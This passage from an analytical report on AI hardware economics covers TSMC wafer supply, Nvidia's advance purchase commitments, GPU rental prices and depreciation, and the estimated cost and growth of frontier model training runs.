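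Both increases together would barely change the price of an accelerator. A $20,000 wafer would cost about $25,300 after rises of 15% and 10%. If a wafer yields 37 good dies of Rubin's size, the two dies in each chip would cost less than $300 more, or about 0.5% of Rubin's estimated price of $55,000. Accelerator designers would probably pay far more than that for extra wafers. TSMC therefore largely allocates wafers among customers rather than selling them to the highest bidder, and a customer's order history and long-term plans can matter as much as its willingness to pay.

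### From capital spending to finished chips

The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not exceed its previous peak until 2025. The company plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 and expects spending to keep rising with demand, according to Focus Taiwan. The broker CLSA forecasts $80 billion in 2027 and $90 billion in 2028.

Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). TSMC needs a cleanroom, a large space with almost no dust, before it can install equipment. Equipment suppliers now take up to eight months to deliver, so a late order can leave a finished cleanroom empty. Once production starts, a wafer spends several months in the factory, then testing, packaging and assembly take about another 10 weeks before the accelerator goes on sale.

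A new factory produces its first chips roughly two and a half to three and a half years after the decision to build it, and takes longer to reach full output. Much of the capacity available in 2027 therefore depends on decisions made in 2024 and early 2025, when TSMC was spending far less. TSMC expects its next 3nm factories to start volume production in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028.

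TSMC can add some capacity sooner by converting 5nm equipment to 3nm or by shifting wafers from phone makers to AI companies. Samsung expects global phone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026, partly because memory has become expensive. At Chiam and colleagues' rates, 10% of the N3 wafers planned for phones would be enough for about 280,000 Rubins. That is about 1% of the accelerators DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027, and each would still need HBM.

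### Nvidia's advance orders

Nvidia secures its supply by committing to purchases years ahead. The company reports that its commitments for parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory. Tom's Hardware reports that they had reached $390 billion by October, again mainly because of multiyear memory agreements.

| Purchases due | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
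|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

The amount due in fiscal 2028 more than doubled in three months and is now about as large as Nvidia's expected production costs for that year. Nvidia's forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 and, with 75% growth, $741 billion in fiscal 2028. At a gross margin of 72–73%, production costs in fiscal 2028 would be $200–207 billion. The comparison is inexact because some of the purchases will go into products that Nvidia sells later, but it suggests that Nvidia has already ordered most of what it needs to meet its forecast.

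Nvidia can also pay suppliers in advance to help them build capacity. It recently signed a packaging agreement with Amkor worth almost $3 billion, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). But Nvidia must honour its commitments even if demand falls. The 2025 restriction on the H20 cost it $4.5 billion, and its commitments are now far larger.

Nvidia's rivals have to compete for the memory that Nvidia has not ordered. Samsung's long-term agreements with ten large customers, including phone and car-electronics companies as well as cloud providers, already cover 60–70% of its production capacity. Google and Amazon are large enough to sign similar agreements, so Nvidia's orders do not shut them out. But a company that decides in 2027 to make far more accelerators than planned will find most of the memory already sold.

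Smaller companies have less bargaining power. The New Indian Express reports that the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that uses memory other than HBM, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and now costs $16,000 in NVIDIA's online store. CloudPe, an Indian cloud provider, bought many of its GPUs before prices rose, but still expects GPU rental prices in India to increase by 15–20% over the next 12 to 18 months.

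## What does an hour of accelerator time cost, and why did rents rise in 2026?

An hour on an H100 costs its owner about $2.40 if the server lasts five years and is busy 70% of the time. Rents on one-year contracts fell to $1.70 an hour by October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Short-term prices for newer chips have risen much faster since then, and a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November. Rents rose even though Nvidia was delivering far more chips than a year earlier, so the main cause is growing demand for running AI models.

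### The owner's cost per hour

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, needed an hourly cost for a study of how AI services bill for hidden reasoning. Their model starts with an eight-GPU server at $285,000. Networking and storage add 18%, which brings the outlay to $336,300. The owner repays it over five years at 9.33% interest. With equal yearly instalments, as on a mortgage, the payment is:

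**Yearly payment = outlay × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))**

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. The result is about $87,200 a year. Operations cost another 3.5% of the outlay, or $11,800. Hosting, which covers the building, cooling and power supply, costs $150 a month for each kilowatt. For a 10.2-kilowatt server, with 10% added, that is $20,200 a year.

The total of $119,200, divided by the 70,080 hours that eight chips provide in a year, is $1.70 an hour. But the chips have work for only 70% of those hours, so each busy hour has to bring in $2.43, which Feng and Stiller round to $2.40:

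| Part of the cost | Per busy hour |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | $1.37 |
| Interest | $0.41 |
| Hosting | $0.41 |
| Operations | $0.24 |
| Total | $2.43 |

The 70% is a share of hours, not utilisation: a chip can be busy all day at 40% of its peak speed.

The result depends heavily on how long the server lasts and how often it is idle:

| Useful life | Busy 90% of the time | Busy 70% | Busy 50% |
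|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.63 | $3.38 | $4.73 |
| 5 years | $1.89 | $2.43 | $3.40 |
| 6 years | $1.71 | $2.19 | $3.07 |

Losing two of the five years raises the cost by about as much as letting the busy share fall from 70% to 50%.

These figures exclude electricity, which adds about 15 cents an hour at Feng and Stiller's price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Large buyers pay much less for the hardware. SemiAnalysis estimated that the largest buyers paid $24,000 per chip for a server in 2025. At that price, the same model gives $1.24 an hour for a chip that is never idle. This is close to SemiAnalysis' own figure of $1.17 for a hyperscaler, so cheaper hardware and little idle time could explain most of the difference between the two estimates.

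### Building the data centre as well

Feng and Stiller assumed that the owner rents space in someone else's building. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also estimated the cost of building the data centre. They priced a rack of 72 GB200 chips at $3 million. Electrical systems add $530,000, cooling $380,000, the building $240,000, land $120,000 and other items $240,000, for a total of about $4.5 million, or $62,500 per chip. Running the rack costs $190,000 a year, more than half of it for electricity.

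A GB200 costs about $2.60 per hour of use, assuming 70% use, 9.33% interest, and a lifespan of five years for the rack and 15 for everything around it. In October 2025, cloud companies advertised the same chip at $10.50 to $16 an hour. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore concluded that a new data centre earns back its cost in about a year.

That payback period is probably an underestimate for most operators, because large customers negotiate discounts from the advertised price. At $3.68 an hour, one index price for the closely related B200, a rack busy 90% of the time would take about 2.4 years to earn back $4.5 million. Carpinelli and colleagues say their estimate leaves out long-contract discounts, idle time and the cost of cloud software, among other things.

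### What an hour rents for

The rise in H100 rents came after a long fall. In the first half of 2023, one-year contracts cost $2.70–3.40 an hour, according to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By October 2025 the range had dropped to $1.45–1.95, with a midpoint of $1.70. It then rose to $2.00–2.70 in March 2026 and $2.10–2.70 in April.

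At a rent of $1.70 an hour, a new owner could not recover the full cost of a $285,000 server. Including electricity, the cost was $1.85 an hour even if customers paid for every hour of the year. Part of the increase therefore only brought rents back to a level at which buying more servers made sense.

Newer chips rose more. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the price-tracking startup Ornn, calculated in October 2026 that rents since January had risen by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, as Asianet Newsable reports. Both companies have an interest in the subject. Ornn arranges short-term rentals, and Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund led its $33 million seed round, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*

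Nvidia described a similar trend in November. Colette Kress, now also its interim chief executive, said that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction, and that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). In March, SemiAnalysis had found customers renewing H100 rentals at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

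EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest prices for all four chips, from 28 November: $2.95 an hour for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. These are a rough guide, because the article calls them "implied" prices without explaining the term or naming the index.

### Why H100 prices differ between indexes

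In mid-October 2026, one measure put the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour and another put it at $3.53, 29% more. The lower figure is an average of completed rentals, weighted by size, at neoclouds, which are companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out accelerators. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

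Large customers usually get a lower price per hour, so an average weighted by volume tends to be below a median that counts every advertisement equally. The advertisements also cover on-demand use, which a customer can stop at any time, and some may be for chips that no one can get. SemiAnalysis reported in March that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU.

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month for its one-year index and checks the answers against transactions. The prices assume that the customer pays about 25% in advance. The firm also publishes a composite index that combines the H100 survey with hourly prices from cloud companies and marketplaces and gives hyperscalers extra weight.

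| H100 measure | Date | Price per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, survey | March 2026 | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Composite of surveys and listed prices | March 2026 | $2.80 | SemiAnalysis |
| Completed neocloud rentals | 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Advertised on-demand rates | 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
| "Implied" price | 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | EconoTimes |

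The composite barely moved between October 2025 and March 2026, from $2.84 to $2.80, while the price of one-year contracts rose by almost 40%. Providers leave their on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, so when demand rises, customers rent the remaining chips before prices go up. The number of unrented chips is therefore a better early sign of a shortage than the on-demand price.

Comparing H100 prices from different indexes can show a rise or fall that never happened. For example, March's $2.35 and October's $3.53 differ by 50%, but much of that increase comes from comparing a contract price with an advertised one.

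S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service publishes reference prices for oil and gas, has also launched daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. It prices on-demand and interruptible use separately, which should remove one source of confusion.

### Is the newer chip cheaper per operation?

Dividing the rents of 28 November by each chip's 16-bit speed gives the price of the same amount of arithmetic:

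| Chip | Rent per hour | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Hourly rent per 1,000 trillion FLOP/s | Per 10¹⁸ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 989 | $2.98 | $2.07 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 989 | $6.96 | $4.83 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 2,250 | $4.23 | $2.94 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 2,500 | $4.34 | $3.01 |

At these prices, a renter pays 42% more per 16-bit operation on a B200 than on an H100. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast but costs 3.2 times as much. (The B300's speed is the GB300's rating, which may be slightly too high for other versions of the chip.)

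The newer chip can still be the better choice for inference. In the SemiAnalysis tests with MiniMax-M2.5, a B200 delivered at least four times the performance per dollar of an H100. The B200 costs more per hour, so it must have been more than four times as fast, which justifies a rent 3.2 times as high. SemiAnalysis also said in March that H100s could offer the best value for training, while large mixture-of-experts models ran best on GB300 racks.

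SemiAnalysis' composite index gives the opposite result for 16-bit arithmetic. At $2.82 an hour for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200, an operation costs 43% less on the B200. However, the B200 price appears to date from April, and the index gives extra weight to hyperscalers. If Ornn's percentage increases also apply to the November prices, the B200 rented for only about twice as much as the H100 in January, so the B200 was slightly cheaper per operation then. It probably lost that advantage during 2026, at least for customers who rent at short notice.

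The H200's price is harder to explain, because the chip costs more than twice as much to rent as the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed. Its larger memory is useful for inference, but the price also rose 14.7% in a single week, which may mean that few H200s were available and a handful of rentals set the price.

### Demand, supply and credit

Rents can rise because customers want more compute or because operators supply less, and supply did not fall. NVIDIA reports that its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. Price increases account for some of that growth, but buyers still received much more computing power. That would normally have lowered rents if demand had stayed the same.

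SemiAnalysis attributes the demand mainly to agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. Demand also came from image and video generation and from the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented chips. Anthropic makes Claude Code, one of the most popular coding agents, and its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter.

Kress gave a related explanation in November, saying that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May and usage had grown. These changes would raise rents only if each chip also produced many more tokens. If token prices fall by 60% and rent rises by 35%, a chip has to produce 3.4 times as many tokens per hour for its revenue to cover the same share of the rent. Better software and newer chips can provide some of that increase, and some of the fall in token prices may come from customers choosing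 cheaper models.

Supply limits kept operators from installing more chips. By the end of March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis. As memory became more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or cancelled new data centres because expected profits had shrunk.

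When new servers become more expensive, old ones also become more valuable, because a customer's alternative is a new server at the higher price. In Feng and Stiller's model, a 20% increase in server prices adds about 40 cents to each busy hour. Server prices would have to rise by about a third to account for the whole 65-cent increase in one-year H100 rents.

Customers made the shortage worse by holding on to the chips they rented. SemiAnalysis found that companies with on-demand chips refused to give them up, and that AI labs renewed their H100 contracts instead of releasing the chips. Some customers divided their clusters and sublet the parts. Rising rents can encourage customers to hold on to chips, because a company that expects rents to go up has a reason to rent early.

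Tighter credit is a weaker explanation for the increase so far. Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips, and in October shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell sharply over concerns about debt and returns. But one-year rents had mostly risen by March. Raising the interest rate in the cost model from 9.33% to 15% would also add only 27 cents to the hourly cost, less than half of the increase in those rents. Some borrowers could still raise large sums. Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres.

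Credit could matter more in 2027, because some operators can borrow only if Nvidia guarantees part of the deal, and Kress has become more careful about these guarantees. She said in November that Nvidia would still help strong customers, but some existing guarantees would lapse if a project was late or failed to find other funding, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge*. If fewer neoclouds can finance new data centres, the chips they already own will face less competition.

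### Do GPUs last three years or six?

Depreciation is the part of a purchase price that an owner records as a cost each year. A chip that costs $42,000, including its share of the server and network, depreciates by $14,000 a year over three years or $7,000 a year over six. Operators that assume six years therefore report higher profits. Until late 2025, many financial analysts thought six years was unrealistic because better chips would soon make old ones worthless. Carpinelli and colleagues add that heat may wear GPUs out faster, although owners can move older chips to less demanding work.

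Rents provide a test. If an H100's earning power declined in a straight line from the $3.05 midpoint of early 2023, it would have followed one of these paths:

| | Actual one-year rent | Six-year line | Three-year line |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.78 | $0.51 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | $1.53 | $0 |

Even at its lowest, the H100's rent was close to the six-year line and more than three times the three-year figure. By April 2026 it was 57% above the six-year line.

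That 57% is the gap between the actual rent and a hypothetical one. H100 rents themselves rose by about 35% from January to April 2026, from a midpoint of $1.78 to $2.40. The gap is larger than the increase because the line kept falling while the rent rose.

In October, Andreessen Horowitz reported that the H200's rent had risen 160% since January, and that rents for all the GPUs it tracked were 9% to 143% above a falling six-year straight line. The H200 therefore rented for 2.6 times its January price but at most 2.43 times its straight-line value. Since the line only falls, the H200 must have been below it in January, which gave the sceptics some evidence at the time.

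We can also use the price history to estimate when an H100 paid for itself. Suppose an owner bought one at the beginning of 2023 at Feng and Stiller's prices, rented it out 90% of the time and signed a new one-year contract each January. After three years, the rent would have covered all but about $3,200, in 2023 dollars, of the upfront cost, running costs and 9.33% interest. The owner would break even after about three and a half years.

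An owner who bought a chip a year later missed the highest rents. At January 2026 rents, the chip would take five years to break even, or a little over four if it rented for $2.40 an hour from the start of 2027. Both owners therefore need their chips to last more than three years, and recent rents suggest that they will. Once bought, an H100 costs only about 60 cents an hour to run, so it can keep earning money long after its rent falls below the full hourly cost of a new one.

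Older chips and longer contracts also support a six-year useful life. The A100, which came out in 2020, costs more to rent than it did in January. In October, a Chinese provider offered 128 H100 servers for five years at 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $2.20, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. No customer had signed yet, but the provider evidently expected the chips to be useful into the 2030s.

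For now, six years is a better assumption than three for a chip's useful life, and three is clearly too short for the H100. But some of the evidence comes from a period of shortage, and no H100 is six years old yet. If AI labs move their work to new GB300 or Rubin data centres and let their H100 contracts end, many old chips could come onto the market at once. A B300 bought at today's prices will also have to compete with whatever Nvidia sells in 2030.

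### Who pays the higher rents

The largest AI labs pay little of the increase at first, because they rent most of their compute for four or five years at an agreed price. SemiAnalysis describes deals for 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300s. A long contract also lets the operator borrow against the promised income for the same number of years. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the compute on to a lab, so that the lender can rely on the hyperscaler's credit.

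Smaller labs and AI startups more often rent for one to three years. Their price is fixed until the contract ends, and then they have to renew at the new price. A company that rented 1,000 H100s for a year at $1.70 per GPU-hour would have paid $14.9 million, and renewing for another year at $2.35 would raise that to $20.6 million. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because they also attract large labs that need more chips than their long contracts provide.

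Companies that rent for less than three months are the most exposed to rising rents. They mostly get leftover capacity, and in March some were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s on Amazon's cloud. Many are startups that cannot afford to commit for longer or to pay a quarter of a contract in advance.

Operators face the opposite risk. An operator with short contracts can raise its prices quickly, as many did in 2026, but would also be the first to lose income if rents fell. One with five-year contracts doesn't benefit from higher rents until those contracts expire.

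The exchange operators CME and ICE both plan to offer futures contracts on compute. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* explains that a startup could use such a contract to fix the price of compute it will need next year, and a neocloud such as CoreWeave could use one to protect itself against a fall in prices. CME missed its target date of 5 October, and neither exchange had regulatory approval in November. The American regulator has asked for comments on compute futures. One open question is whether an hour on one company's GPU is similar enough to an hour on another's to trade like a barrel of oil.

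## What does a frontier training run cost, and what made runs grow?

Compute for the final training run of each of the largest models released in 2025 cost about $400–500 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $40 million on owned hardware, or perhaps twice that at cloud rental prices. Higher spending accounts for about three-fifths of the recent growth in training compute, and cheaper hardware for about a quarter. Developers spend several times as much on experiments, data generation and models they never release as they do on the final run.

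### Charging a run for its share of the hardware

Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so Cottier and colleagues estimated it from the hardware. They studied 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release. For each model, they estimated the purchase cost per chip, including servers and networking, and subtracted the value the hardware had lost before training began. They then charged the run for the value lost while it lasted:

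**Value at start = purchase cost ÷ e^(0.32 × years since purchase)**

**Amortised cost ≈ value at start × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760**

The 0.32 corresponds to a loss of 28% a year, which matches the rate at which newer chips offered more 32-bit speed per dollar. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. If each chip costs $52,000, including its share of the server and network, the amortised cost is $133 million on new hardware and $97 million on year-old hardware. Buying the 100,000 chips needed to finish in 29 days would cost $5.2 billion, but the owner still has them afterwards. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortised cost of the run.

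The cost estimate does not depend much on how fast hardware loses value. With faster depreciation, the chips are worth less when the run starts, but the run uses up a larger share of their remaining value. Across plausible depreciation rates, the average cost changed by −15% to +10%.

By this method, the cost of a frontier run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues checked this by multiplying the same chip-hours by cloud rental prices. They matched each model to its chip, likely cloud provider and date, and normally used the price of a three-year contract, because private quotes were often well below list prices. This gave growth by a factor of 2.5 a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.1. The agreement supports the hourly prices, but it doesn't test the chip-hours, which are the same in both methods.

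Google's TPUs affect the trend more. Google did not sell them, so the paper estimated a cost of about $5,000 per chip, midway between a low estimate based on manufacturing costs and a high one based on the price of similar GPUs. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs roughly tripled each year.

Only two models had both a published cost and enough detail to check the estimates. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B gives $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a public research project, the final run's share of the budget was about $1.2 million. The cloud estimate was $2 million and the amortised estimate $0.8–0.9 million. The amortised method was too low both times, but two small models are weak evidence.

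### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million, were the most expensive runs in the sample. Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cottier and colleagues' 90% interval is 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. That gives $12–160 million for GPT-4 and $6–150 million for Gemini Ultra, so Gemini Ultra quite possibly cost more.

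For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the paper also estimated the cost of the whole project, including experiments and the pay of researchers, engineers and managers:

| | Share of the final run's cost (average of frontier models) | Share of the whole project's cost (four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% | about 23–29% |
| Other server parts | 29% | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
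| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research and development staff | not included | 29–49% |

The chips' share of the project is what remains of the total hardware share, 47–64%, after subtracting the other server parts and the network.

Staff costs are uncertain because they depend on how much time each person named on a paper spent on the model. Cottier and colleagues assumed that contributors typically earned $330,000 a year, including company stock, and usually spent about a fifth of their working time on the model. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, at 49% of its cost, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Without company stock, staff made up no more than a third of any project's cost.

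Staff costs grew about as fast as compute costs between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the amortised hardware cost of the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million, while staff's share of the total cost hardly changed. Staff costs may no longer keep pace now that compute budgets are in the billions of dollars.

### A billion dollars by 2027?

If training costs multiply by 2.4 each year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they reach $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues therefore projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by then. They also quoted a faster forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year.

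The best-documented run from 2024, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (released in early 2025), probably cost less than half of that. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at a rent of $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. It based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give 185 million GPU-hours and about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with all three inputs at their low ends and $1.2 billion with all three at their high ends.

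xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less. The same article uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training in an example, but the estimate from the cluster supports a higher figure. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also puts the compute for a frontier run at about $500 million.

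Grok 4 fits the historical trend reasonably well. For July 2025, when xAI released it, the trend gives an amortised cost of about $310 million. At cloud rental prices, the trend gives about $680 million, starting from twice GPT-4's amortised cost and growing by a factor of 2.5 each year.

Training costs are not public for any of the closed models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so it is unknown whether any of them cost a billion dollars. Company budgets give a rough idea of what developers could afford, but using them requires knowing how much of a developer's research spending goes into final training runs.

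### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains some models that it never releases. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a project's total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence came from older models. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone used 14% as much compute as the main run, and OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, smaller models used about 63% of the compute.

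More recent company accounts suggest a much larger gap. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' compute budgets for research and development (R&D) with the estimated cost of the models they released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

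| | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |

All three ratios are above Cottier and colleagues' range. The main reason is probably that Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on R&D compute, including basic research and abandoned models, while Cottier and colleagues count only the work towards one model. Neither source separates failed runs from planned experiments. The table measures spending in dollars. Experiments usually have lower utilisation, with pauses and crashed jobs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

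The share of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending that went to final training runs depends on an accounting assumption. Press reports based on investor documents put the company's spending that year at $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which turns the $1 billion into $2 billion of actual spending and gives the total of $5 billion. With four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share for final runs about 7%. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the roughly $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs.

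MiniMax's higher share is also uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind them.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy ideas others have already tested. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but all three spent far more on R&D compute than on the final training runs of their released models.

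### What the 2026 budgets imply

Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If final training runs took a tenth of that $5.93 billion, as at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $590 million over the six months. If they took the same share as at MiniMax, they cost $1.3 billion. Each estimate covers all of Anthropic's new models combined. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute between uses.

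OpenAI can more easily afford a billion-dollar run. It has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. R&D was projected to take about $9 billion of the 2025 budget, a little over half. If R&D again takes half and final training runs take a tenth of that, OpenAI would spend about $2.5 billion on final runs in 2026. Cottier and colleagues' projection is therefore plausible for at least one model, though the share spent on final runs may have changed since 2024.

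Larger budgets don't always buy proportionally more operations. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company had secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than multi-year agreements.

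### Larger machines, better chips

Training runs could grow because companies built much larger machines. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, counting the AI chips on one campus as one system. They fitted trends to 57 of these systems, each of which was among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when it began operating.

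The speed of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, so the cost per chip, including its share of the servers and network, rose about 19% a year.

Performance per dollar grew about 30% a year (2.5 divided by 1.9 is 1.3), doubling every two and a half years. This is slower than the 40–49% a year for recent chip purchases, partly because Pilz and colleagues measure only 16-bit speed and their data end before Blackwell chips became common.

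The fastest machines at the start and end of the period seem to contradict this rate. In 2019 the fastest was Summit, a US government system with 27,648 V100s that cost about $200 million. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s and an estimated cost of $7 billion. Colossus was 57 times as fast but cost 35 times as much, so performance per dollar improved by a factor of only 1.6 in six years.

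Summit's low price explains the difference. It cost about $7,200 per chip, while a V100 with its share of the server and network cost around $24,000 in 2018, based on Cottier and colleagues' prices. Pilz and colleagues note that public projects often get larger discounts. At the commercial price, performance per dollar would have grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year between the two machines, before adjusting for inflation, in line with the fitted trend.

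These growth rates are rough. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

### Where did growth of five times a year come from?

Training compute for the largest models grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. Epoch AI put the rate for the most compute-intensive models at five times a year in September 2025. If the separate trends are right, they should multiply to about the same number:

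| Source of growth | Factor per year | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the leading machines | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 16-bit performance per dollar | 1.32 | 2.5 |
| Faster growth of company-owned machines | 1.08 | 2.7 |
| Shorter number formats | 1.11 | 3.0 |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Higher utilisation | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Remainder | 1.08 | 5.0 |

The third row is included because companies do nearly all frontier training, and their machines grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 2.5 for all leading systems. The fourth reflects 8-bit arithmetic. When Pilz and colleagues rated each company machine by its fastest format, annual growth rose from 2.7 to 3.0 times. Their own calculation reaches only 4.2 because they assume utilisation stays at 40%; the 1.1 comes from Epoch AI's estimate for 22 models.

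The remaining 8% a year is too small to need a separate explanation. The product of 4.6 already falls within the interval of 3.6 to 4.9, and the estimates of four and five times a year cover different models and years. Runs may also have used a growing share of the largest machines. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed required for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year, compared with 3.0-fold for the machines, but the difference was not statistically significant. They held utilisation constant, so a real increase in utilisation would explain most of the difference.

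Growth in run length is a less certain part of the calculation. Pilz and colleagues use 1.4 times a year for the ten largest runs, but Cottier and colleagues cite 1.2 times for a different selection of models. With 1.2, the product would be 4.0 and the remainder 1.26, which would be harder to dismiss.

A longer run also costs more, because it occupies the machine for more days. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and duration by 1.4, which together imply that the cost of a run grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 2.4 is somewhat lower, but its interval includes 2.7. Pilz and colleagues suggest that rising staff costs partly explain why training costs grew faster than hardware costs, but the 2.4 covers only hardware and energy, and longer runs are enough to explain the gap.

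Higher spending per run accounts for about 61% of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Better performance per dollar and shorter number formats together account for 24%, and higher utilisation for 6%. If spending per run had stayed constant, training compute would have grown by a factor of only about 1.6 a year.

Throughout the period, the largest machines were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. The best-equipped company could therefore have attempted a much larger run. The capacity that the largest runs didn't use was available for experiments and for serving users.

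### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

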